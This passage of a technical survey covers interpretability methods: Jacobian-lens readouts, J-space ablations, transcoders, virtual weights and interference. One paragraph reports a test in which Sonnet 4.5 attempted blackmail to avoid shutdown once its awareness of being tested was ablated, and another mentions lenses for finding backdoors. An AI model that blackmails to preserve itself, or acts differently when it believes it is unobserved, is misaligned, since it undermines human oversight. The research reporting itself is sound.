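Swaps test one concept at a time. To test many tasks, Gurnee and colleagues removed whatever the J-space contained. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the activation's components along the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared the ten tokens to which the unmodified model gave the highest next-token probabilities, so that the ablation would disrupt intermediate steps instead of the next token. The light, medium and heavy versions covered different ranges of layers.

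Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but it changed predictions on ordinary text much less.

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even with heavy ablation | Multiple choice (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) |
| Fell well below the level of unmodified Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia (TriviaQA), two-step questions, translation, writing sonnets |
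| Smaller loss when the model wrote out its reasoning | School mathematics (GSM8K), with and without written steps |

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is needed for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. They explain the mathematics results by proposing that written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

But all the unaffected tasks also have the model select an answer from the prompt or from a few fixed labels, while nearly all the impaired tasks require it to produce its own. This would explain why the ablation impaired performance on trivia questions but not on multiple-choice questions, even though both depend heavily on recalling facts. The ablation may also impair longer answers more, because it spares only words that are likely to come next and can remove a word the model will need later.

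The researchers removed random directions over the medium range of layers as a control for the two-step questions and ordinary text, but used Haiku as the comparison for the fourteen tasks. A random direction usually overlaps little with an activation, so removing one disturbs the model less than removing a strongly active vector, unless the experimenter matches the sizes of the two changes. The differences between tasks are therefore more informative than the damage to any one task. *J-Space* also cautions that stronger ablations, or ablations in later layers, can make the model's text incoherent, so the selectivity is substantial but not absolute.

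*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment that avoids the difference between selecting and producing an answer. It uses sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "river" always ends a sequence that starts with "violin". Removing J-space content impaired prediction of the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. The answer is a single word in both cases, so its length can't explain the difference, though a longer gap may make the task harder.

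Ablations are harder to interpret when the model writes a long reply. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of replies in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda objects that the ablation may just have stopped the model from writing those words. What the model has already written affects the rest of its reply, so omitting a statement such as "this is a test" could by itself change its behaviour.

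Nanda still expects some direct effect, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in the about 52 replies that didn't mention a test. At the 7% rate seen under ablation, about four of those replies would have included an attempt.

### How later layers and heads use these directions

A direction that many operations can use should connect to many parts of the model. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this in the weights, without choosing a task. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they measured how strongly the next MLP block responds to it compared with random directions $r$:

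$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}(v)\rVert}{\text{median}_r\,\lVert \text{MLP}(r)\rVert}.$$

The gain rose to about 10 in the middle layers for J-lens vectors but stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons write to. When each neuron's input weights were compared with J-lens vectors and an equal number of neuron directions from an adjacent layer, a J-lens vector was the closest match for 60–65% of neurons in the middle layers, up from about 15% in earlier layers.

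An acknowledged limitation of the gain is that it is measured by feeding the MLP a single direction alone, whereas a real activation contains many other things that change which neurons respond. A high gain shows that the weights can respond strongly to a direction, but they may not do so on a particular prompt.

The researchers looked for attention heads that specialize in carrying J-space content between positions. They scored each head on how much it amplifies J-lens vectors and on whether its output for each vector is closer to that vector than to the others. They called the top 1% of middle-layer heads on these two measures "broadcast heads". The best heads for other sets of directions, including a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors, scored clearly lower.

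The next table compares the effects of disabling these heads with those of disabling equally many random heads from the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 lens tokens that remained, in the most affected middle layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the predicted next token changed | 5% | 2% |

Disabling the broadcast heads also reduced how often the model reported injected thoughts, from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not. This is good evidence that the broadcast heads carry the injected concept from the user's message to the reply. Disabling them had little effect on ordinary predictions, so their importance also depends on the task.

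J-lens vectors connected more strongly to attention heads' value and output weights than to their query and key weights, so they seem to matter more for what heads copy than for where heads attend. Attribution with frozen attention may therefore capture much of their effect, but their connections to query and key weights were still stronger than those of random directions.

In a separate commentary in the same collection, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that the strong connections may result from how the lens selects its vectors. A method that selects directions with large effects on the output will tend to find directions that later components respond to. The rotated copy doesn't rule this out, because rotation keeps the angles between the vectors but discards the property the lens selected them for. Butlin and colleagues also find the evidence on heads inconclusive, since a high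 average score could come from heads that each carry only part of the J-space.

### What admits a concept, and which tasks use it

The paired questions show that a task can bring a concept into the J-space, but nobody knows how. Attention must be involved, because information in the question can reach the passage only through attention. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the heads that do this or what those heads write. The broadcast heads carry concepts that are already in the J-space, so this role doesn't explain how concepts enter it.

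Butlin and colleagues think this gap matters because the J-space may not be a single system. Concepts useful for arithmetic and concepts useful for fiction could enter it by separate mechanisms and affect later layers differently. They might share little except a tendency to influence future words, which is what the lens selects for.

Predicting which tasks will use the J-space is also difficult. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task uses it when the prompt determines which operation an intermediate result must go to, and bypasses it when the computation is routine. They concede that they can't apply this rule to an arbitrary task in advance. The rule can't predict anything if "routine" just means that the J-space turned out not to matter.

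A failed intervention also does not show that a task bypasses the J-space. Nanda notes that J-lens vectors only approximate the directions a model uses, so removing one may leave much of the concept in place. Compensating with a stronger intervention also amplifies the error in the vector. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate results in some shared format, but is less sure of the detailed claims about that format's properties. Results on poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate in Qwen, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a less capable model.

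## Separating fixed weights from activity on one prompt

An averaged Jacobian describes what many contexts have in common, but averaging can cancel large effects whose sign changes between contexts. Researchers can avoid averaging by describing the model with suitable learned features. One feature's direct effect on another is then the first feature's activation on the prompt multiplied by a weight that is the same on every prompt.

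### Transcoders

The main obstacle to such a split is the MLP. Suppose one sparse autoencoder supplies a feature before an MLP, with activation $z$, and another supplies a feature after it, with activation $z'$. If $y$ is the MLP's output, the usual attribution is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}.$$

The last factor includes the slope of every neuron in the MLP, so it changes with the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of why this matters. An experiment on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. It would not show whether English surnames also activate the later feature on other prompts, or whether the Polish surname feature is ever active without it.

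Their solution was to replace the MLP with a transcoder, the same kind of wide, sparse substitute that Ameisen and colleagues later used for attribution graphs. For an MLP input $x$, it computes

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimizes

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a(x)\rVert_1.$$

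The first term makes the transcoder match the MLP, and the second keeps most activations at zero. Each feature $i$ has an encoder vector $e_i$, which determines how active it is, and a decoder vector $d_i$, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input. The nonlinear step is therefore inside the features, and the connection from one feature's output to a later feature's input is linear. At a single token position, feature $i$ contributes

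$$\underbrace{a_i}_{\text{changes with the prompt}}\;\underbrace{(d_i\cdot e_j)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

to the input of a later feature $j$.

For example, let the target feature's encoder vector be $(1, 2, -1)$. Source P has the decoder vector $(1, 1, 1)$, so its fixed weight is $1 + 2 - 1 = 2$. Source Q has the decoder vector $(2, 0, 3)$, so its fixed weight is $2 - 3 = -1$.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
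|---|---|---|
| Activation of P | 3 | 1 |
| Activation of Q | 0 | 4 |
| Contribution of P (weight 2) | 6 | 2 |
| Contribution of Q (weight −1) | 0 | −4 |
| Total input to the target | 6 | −2 |
| Target's activation after ReLU | 6 | 0 |

The contributions differ between the prompts only because the activations do. On the second prompt, P still raises the target's input, but the target stays off. P can therefore affect a later feature through this target on the first prompt but not on the second, even though every weight along the path is constant. In models with normalization, each contribution is also divided by a number that depends on the prompt.

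The fixed part can be informative without any prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied one feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were fragments such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames.

The split is only useful if transcoder features are good units. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in about as many transcoder features (41 of 50) as autoencoder features (38 of 50). But *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that transcoders did better than sparse autoencoders on every metric in every configuration on an artificial model whose true features are known. The average similarity between the autoencoders' output directions and the true ones was only 0.37 to 0.47, even though the model's outputs were the kind of sparse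 sums that autoencoders assume.

### Where attention breaks the split

The factorization covers effects at one position. If an attention head carries feature $i$'s output from position $s$ to position $t$, its contribution to feature $j$ is

$$A_{t,s}\;a_i\;\big(e_j^{\top}W_O W_V\,d_i\big).$$

The last factor is still fixed, but the attention weight $A_{t,s}$ also depends on the prompt. In the two-position head, this weight alone made a sevenfold difference between prompts.

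Ameisen and colleagues point out that a list of the fixed factor for every head and every pair of features would be useful only to someone who knows when each head attends where. They add that the list would leave out effects that pass through several heads in turn.

### Cross-layer transcoders and virtual weights

Ordinary transcoders, which each cover one layer, often need a chain of features for something that looks like one step. When Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", these transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

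The fixed connection between two such features is called a virtual weight. If $d_i^{\ell}$ is what feature $i$ writes at layer $\ell$, and the two features read at layers $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$, then

$$V_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_i \le \ell < \ell_j} d_i^{\ell}\Big)\cdot e_j.$$

Multiplying the virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by the source's activation gives the source's direct effect through the residual stream. An edge in an attribution graph is the sum of this effect and the effect carried by frozen attention heads. The virtual weight excludes both the attention effect and any effects that pass through other features.

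The 18-layer model may really contain Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other from layer to layer, and a cross-layer transcoder's simplification hides this. The transcoders are also imperfect substitutes. With the largest one, with 10 million features, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only about 50% of a set of nontrivial prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 processor.

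### Interference

Virtual weights have a worse problem, which would remain even if the features were perfect. A model represents far more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. Nearly every pair then has a nonzero dot product, including pairs of unrelated features. The unwanted part of the weights that results from this overlap is called interference.

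Chance alone can make some of these weights large. In a space of 1,600 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically around 0.025. But among ten million random vectors, the one closest to a given direction would have a dot product of about 0.13, five times the typical value. Learned directions aren't random, but sorting millions of virtual weights by size will still tend to put the most extreme coincidences near the top.

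Ameisen and colleagues found apparent examples of this. For a feature that makes the 18-layer model name a game, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. They then took 1,000 features that were active on addition problems and checked which of their connections the model used in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. This suggests interference but doesn't prove it, because some of those features might be active together in a larger sample.

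One remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues restricted the virtual weights to features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for sums ending in 5, for example, received input from features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

### Weighting by co-activation

For wider use, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active the two features are together. Expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues also computed, is

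$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}.$$

The expectation is over token positions in a dataset, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)$ is 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. ERA is thus the average contribution along the residual stream, counting only positions where the target is active. The target-weighted version (TWERA) is

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

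Here the average of the source's activation gives more weight to positions where the target is strongly active. Ameisen and colleagues prefer this weighting because weak activations often mix unrelated meanings. Unlike ERA, it also doesn't penalize rare targets.

Suppose a dataset has four tokens, on which the target's activations are 4, 1, 0 and 0.

| Source | Source's activations | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
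|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| B | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same ERA, but A has four times the TWERA because it is active where the target is strongest. C has a larger virtual weight than either, but its ERA and TWERA are both zero because it is never active with the target. D also scores zero on both, which is a mistake if D is the reason the target is off at the fourth token, because both measures miss inhibition that turns the target off completely.

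Sorting by TWERA made the game feature's connections much easier to interpret. It kept the sensible ones near the top, including one from a feature for ultimate frisbee, and removed many unrelated concepts. However, TWERA does more than filter out interference. It also gave high scores to some connections with extremely small virtual weights, because frequent co-activation can make up for a tiny weight.

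Neither measure includes information that attention carries between positions. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, attention heads copy the name from its first appearance to the end of the text. Neither measure would count this copying toward the connection between a feature at the earlier position and one at the later position, however often it happened.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that uses statistical outliers among a feature's weights, rather than co-activation statistics, to predict which tokens activate the feature. It then runs the model on those tokens and discards any that don't activate the feature. For features that respond to particular tokens, its descriptions were as good as or better than those from methods that use a dataset and a second language model. But the outlying connections didn't always hold across contexts,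 and the check is unsuitable for features that respond to a context instead of a token.

### A toy model of interference

To study interference where they knew the right answer, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a small network to copy 100 sparse features through a space of only 20 dimensions. The network computes

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}W x + b),$$

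where $W$ has 20 rows and 100 columns. The virtual weights are the entries of $W^{\top}W$. Perfect copying needs only the 100 diagonal entries, but the bottleneck makes many of the other 9,900 nonzero. When the researchers trained two networks from different random starting points, the diagonal weights were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

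In this case, size alone nearly separates the real weights from the interfering ones. The researchers then had a network approximate a more complicated set of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. There, the real and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

Olah and colleagues propose two definitions of interference: the difference between a network's weights and the ideal weights it would have without the bottleneck, or the weights whose removal doesn't raise the loss. Both take too much compute to apply to every weight in a large model, so they compared substitutes that take less, including versions of the two co-activation measures. The substitutes looked much more promising when judged by how much of the weights' total benefit they kept than by how many real weights they found. Olah and colleagues call the work very preliminary and ask readers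 to place low confidence in it.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for the same thing in a model trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, no normalization and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and output logits, including those that run through attention. This gave 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters.

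They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions. If $p$ is the vector of output probabilities and $\Delta$ is the vector of changes the weight makes to the logits, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(\Delta)\big],$$

a second-order estimate of the KL divergence between predictions with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $k$, this becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2\,\mathbb{E}[s^2 p_k(1-p_k)]$. A weight that raises a logit by 1 scores 0.125 where the token has a probability of 50%, but only 0.0005 where it has a probability of 0.1%. Large weights to implausible tokens are therefore ineffective.

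Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight. For a weight to a logit, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1-p_k(1-e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(k \text{ is the correct token})\big].$$

With the same increase of 1 and a probability of 50%, this is 0.62 if token $k$ is correct and −0.38 if it isn't. Such a weight helps overall if the token is correct more than 38% of the time. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight helps or hurts on average.

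In one example, the model completes the capitalized word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where "E" follows the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the predictions makes them worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moves "E" to second place, behind "T", and puts plausible capitalized endings at the top. The "utions" weight is stronger evidence of interference than the unused connections in the 18-layer model because it is based on harm to the loss. It also doesn't depend on a transcoder, since both ends are ordinary tokens.

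Large weights aren't always misleading. The largest ones from a feature for Chinese text were quite helpful, and went to tokens used in Chinese characters and punctuation. Sorting weights by effectiveness can also leave some harmful ones near the top, as it did for a feature that responds to the ends of French words.

A feature's direct weights can also mislead when input through attention cancels their effect. One feature, which is active at line breaks in code, had its largest positive weights from token positions. Position also reached the feature through the attention heads, and the two inputs nearly cancelled, leaving a roughly constant sum. The feature distinguished line breaks through negative weights from other whitespace tokens, which kept it off unless attention supplied a strong signal. Someone reading only the direct weights could easily have concluded that the feature responded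 to particular places in the text.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. The full model's loss on new text was 3.38 nats per token.

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Most of the weights are therefore nearly irrelevant. Almost all of the weights with the largest effects were helpful, and the strongest of these had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, the total benefit of the helpful ones was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones.

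The number of weights that remain is discouraging. Removing 85% leaves about 50 million, and removing 99% leaves roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters but makes performance much worse. About 48% of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the benefit, but that is still 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's parameter count, and the estimate ignores the combined effect of removing many weights at once. They conclude that better filters won't be enough and that the model needs a better set of features.

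The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses splitting a model's weights directly into components instead of first finding features in its activations. It notes that no one has tested whether this method separates real connections from interference in cases where the interference is known. Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between such components.

### Training for sparse connections

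Another approach is to train the features so that few connections matter in the first place. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one autoencoder on an MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$. If $J$ is the Jacobian from the first set of features to the second, and $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$ are the reconstructions, they minimize

$$\text{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \text{MSE}(y,\hat{y}) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|.$$

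The last term penalizes large derivatives, so each output feature comes to depend on fewer input features. With 32,000 features on each side, $J$ has about a billion entries per token, but each autoencoder allows only $k = 32$ active features at a time, which leaves at most 1,024 entries to compute. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes. One ordinary autoencoder took 33 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 6 minutes to the time for training two.

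In Pythia models, the penalty made the Jacobians much sparser with only a slight loss of reconstruction quality, as long as $\lambda$ wasn't too large. The features were about as interpretable as before. Jacobians were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the method finds structure the model learned.

Even where the derivative is small, a larger change to the input could have a large effect, so Farnik and colleagues lowered input features by 1, a big step given the median activation of 2.5. For 97.7% of pairs of input and output features, the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly. In most of the exceptions, the step pushed the output feature below its threshold and switched it off.

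This shows that the derivatives hold for large steps on a given prompt, but not that they are the same on every prompt. The test changed one feature and kept the rest at their current values, but the Jacobian still contains the slopes of the MLP's neurons, which other features can change. The method's short list of connections may therefore differ from one token to the next. The weak connections are also not exactly zero. Farnik and colleagues applied the method only to single MLP layers of an older design, and left the interpretation of individual connections to later work.

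Training a sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder includes learning a mask that switches each virtual weight on or off, so that a feature depends on the same few earlier features in every context. This targets interference directly, but an early trial on the six-layer Pythia-70M gave ambiguous results. Reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, and many of the connections looked sensible. But the inspected features typically had around a hundred connections each, many features stopped activating during training, and the error was high even without a mask. The trial also still used the original model's attention patterns. Memory is a further problem, because the mask needs an entry for every pair of features. With a thousand times as many features, it would need a million times as much memory.

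*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes a newer method that trains each layer's transcoder to predict the next layer's sparse features, starting at the output and working backwards. This may suppress features that contribute little to the prediction, but those features could still affect the model's output.

Sparse connections are easier to read but aren't necessarily the ones the model uses. Turner and colleagues cite Drori, who replicated work on transformers trained with mostly zero weights and found that the resulting circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

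### Comparison with averaged Jacobians

| | Held fixed | Averaged | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged Jacobian | The source and target layers | Derivatives over prompts and positions | Effects that cancel between contexts |
| Virtual weight | The features' directions | Nothing | Effects through attention or other features, and whether the two features are ever active together |
| ERA and TWERA | The features' directions and virtual weights | Feature activations over a dataset | Effects through attention or other features, and complete inhibition |

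The key-flip task shows the main advantage of features. When an observation has opposite effects under two equally common keys, the effects cancel and the average Jacobian is zero. A transcoder could avoid this cancellation by learning a separate feature for the observation under each key, each with its own fixed weight. ERA and TWERA preserve this advantage because activations are never negative, so both measures either have the same sign as the virtual weight or are zero. But if the transcoder learns a single feature for the observation under either key, that feature's fixed weight can't show the reversal.

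Averaged Jacobians handle attention better. The Jacobian lens includes both the effects that heads carry to later positions and the effects of changing where heads attend, and it needs no transcoder. The two methods also have different errors. Averaging over more varied contexts can shrink the context-specific remainder that Ostrow and colleagues describe, but more text doesn't reduce interference, which comes from the geometry of the features.

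Weighting by co-activation reduces it, but only by making the result depend on a dataset again. Suppose two features are often active together in computer code and never in novels. Their virtual weight is the same for both kinds of text, but their TWERA could be high on code and is zero on novels. Golimblevskaia and colleagues criticize TWERA for this, and the same criticism applies to effectiveness and helpfulness, which also average over a body of text.

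## Tests of averaged Jacobians

An averaged Jacobian also depends on the text used to compute it, and it may not describe a new prompt well. Researchers have tested the Jacobian lens by checking whether its readout contains a concept the model must have computed, by changing activations along its vectors, and by repeating these tests with other prompts, models and ways of constructing the lens.

A readout test only works when the experimenter knows the intermediate concept in advance. Success means that the lens can detect the concept, but the model may not be using it. An intervention tests whether the model uses the concept, although it can also succeed if the vector pushes the model directly towards the answer. Repeating a test with other models or recipes shows how much the result depends on the original set-up, but it also repeats any flaw in the test.

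### Recovering a known concept

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts. On each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that is not in the text and is not the predicted output. The sets cover two-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, the order of arithmetic operations, poetry and typos.

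The lens reads one chosen position, and a concept counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among the top $k$ tokens at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues plot the share of recovered concepts against $\log k$ and use the area under the curve as the score, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first gets 1. Because the $k$ axis is logarithmic, moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from 10 to 1.

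The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets the readout position is a full stop or a line break, where the next token is mostly unrelated to the concept.

One of their examples is a two-step question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The researchers chose their examples to illustrate these failures, so the scores on the six sets are better evidence.

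The scoring is lenient because a concept has to appear only once among the ten tokens at each of 25 layers. It also gives no extra credit for finding a concept at an earlier layer, where the Jacobian lens should have the largest advantage because all three lenses agree near the output. Its modest lead on two-step questions may therefore understate the practical difference.

The ranking reversed when the lenses were used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as its training would suggest. The Jacobian lens did worst, and through most of the network its predictions were further from the model's output than the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as "a feature rather than a defect", because the directions that best predict the output are not those that best reveal the computation behind it.

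The tuned lens supports the argument against scoring lenses on next-token accuracy, since it predicted the next token best but recovered the fewest intermediate concepts. In the first third of the network, its whole predictive advantage over the logit lens came from its constant term, which is the same for every input and so carries no information about the activation. But without next-token accuracy, researchers can only score lenses on prompts written for the purpose, because ordinary text comes with a next token but no list of intermediate concepts.

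### Ablations and swaps

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses by intervention. For each lens, they removed the activation's component along that lens's vector for the intermediate concept. On two-step questions, this changed the output distribution about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, for the J-lens as for either of the other lenses.

A large change in the output doesn't necessarily mean that the ablation removed the intermediate step, though. An ablation removes more of the activation when the vector is closely aligned with it, and KL divergence also rises if the model loses something else. J-lens vectors also come from derivatives of the output, which gives them some built-in advantage on this test.

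Swaps are a more demanding test, because they succeed only if the model gives the answer that fits the new concept. In all three sizes of Claude model, swaps with J-lens vectors succeeded substantially more often than swaps with the other lenses' vectors. Removing logit-lens or tuned-lens vectors still had about half the effect of removing J-lens vectors, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, goes too far in describing those two lenses as largely useless for interventions.

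### Splitting a concept vector

The comparison between lenses doesn't establish whether J-lens vectors capture the part of a concept that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues ran a better test, in which they split concept vectors built without the lens into a J-space component and a remainder.

When the model had to name an item it had thought of, a swap counted as a success if it moved the new item from outside the model's top ten answers into the top five.

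A second experiment used two-step questions. The researchers averaged activations over prompts that implied the same intermediate in different ways, then split the average using 25 J-lens vectors. The J-space component typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance. A swap counted as successful only if the new answer ranked first.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
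|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| J-space components | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with the relevant J-lens coordinates held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

The researchers scaled every change to the same size, which affects how the figures for naming should be interpreted. A J-space component with 6–7% of a concept vector's variance is about a quarter as long as the remainder, so matching their sizes made it almost four times larger, relative to the remainder, than it is in the concept vector. The test therefore compares the effect of each direction per unit of length, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

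This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the experiment on injected thoughts, the model rarely reported the concept from the remainder even when the researchers injected it several times more strongly.

The remainder had a larger effect on the two-step questions, where it changed 28% of the answers. Holding the J-lens coordinates fixed cut this to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through those coordinates in later layers. If so, the remainder helps carry the concept to those coordinates, and editing only the J-space component may change a late copy of the concept while leaving its source in place.

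### Recipes and corpus size

Gurnee and colleagues tested several variants of the Jacobian lens on Sonnet 4.5. One version froze the attention patterns, so that only the value paths contributed. Another kept only the effect of each position on itself, and a third kept only its effects on later positions. They also compared the mean of the prompts' Jacobians with the entry-by-entry median, because some Jacobians were far larger than the rest.

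The recipes gave fairly consistent results. Using the mean and stopping at the penultimate layer recovered slightly more concepts. Freezing attention sometimes increased the causal effect of the vectors, which is surprising because it discards part of the derivative. One explanation is that the discarded part, the pattern path, varies so much between contexts that it adds mostly noise to an average.

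However, the same-position version beat the logit lens only slightly, so most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage comes from including effects on later tokens. This makes sense for a concept like "spider", which the model uses for a later answer but is unlikely to output immediately.

The researchers fitted lenses on between 1 and 1,000 sequences. Ten were enough to beat the logit and tuned lenses, and more text brought only modest improvements. Restricting the kind of text didn't help meaningfully, nor did leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence or the positions before punctuation.

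Ten sequences provide a large sample because each contains thousands of pairs of source and target positions. The result suggests that averaging over positions within a text already removes much of what is specific to any one of them. It doesn't show that the Jacobian for a single pair of positions would be enough.

Comparing the two lenses also gives a rough idea of how much leftover context a lens can contain without performing much worse. Suppose each sequence's average consists of a part shared by all sequences and an unrelated part of equal size. Averaging over $N$ sequences shrinks the unrelated part by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, to 32% of the shared part for ten sequences and 3% for 1,000. If the ten-sequence lens performs almost as well as the 1,000-sequence lens, a leftover of 32% can't have much effect on the ranking of tokens.

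Ostrow and colleagues point out that little text may also suffice because the Jacobian increasingly resembles the identity matrix close to the output. The identity matrix is the same in every context, so no averaging is needed to find it.

Context may still have a substantial influence on what a representation does, despite these results. The tests measure how well one general matrix finds a familiar word, so the score doesn't capture context-specific effects that averaging removes. A curve that levels off at ten sequences shows that the average has stabilized, but the individual Jacobians may still be far from it.

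If so, computing several averages would recover more, while using more text would only refine the single average. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which uses lenses to look for hidden backdoors in fine-tuned models, describes such a method, called the J++-lens. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights.

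### Keeping the strongest position pairs

A small share of position pairs holds most of the Jacobian energy, so Yan and colleagues suspected that the rest were adding noise and fitted lenses using only the strongest pairs. They used Qwen3-8B, 200 examples from Wikipedia articles and the same six kinds of task as Gurnee and colleagues.

The measure of concept recall is the number of combinations of layer and position at which the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens. The measure of next-token readout is the number of consecutive layers, ending at the last one the lens reads, at which the true next token ranked first. The table gives averages over the six tasks.

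| Position pairs used | Concept recall | Next-token layers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.71 | 0.94 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 0.98 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 1.00 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 0.98 |
| All except same-position pairs | 15.02 | 0.63 |
| Same-position pairs only | 17.07 | 1.00 |

Keeping the strongest 20% raised concept recall by 18%. Multilingual prompts accounted for about two-fifths of the gain, with their score rising from 40.07 to 48.40, while the score on two-step questions fell slightly, from 16.58 to 16.35. The measure also increases when a lens shows a concept in more places, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the lens found concepts it had previously missed. Without error bars, it is hard to tell how much of the gain would appear in a new set of 200 examples.

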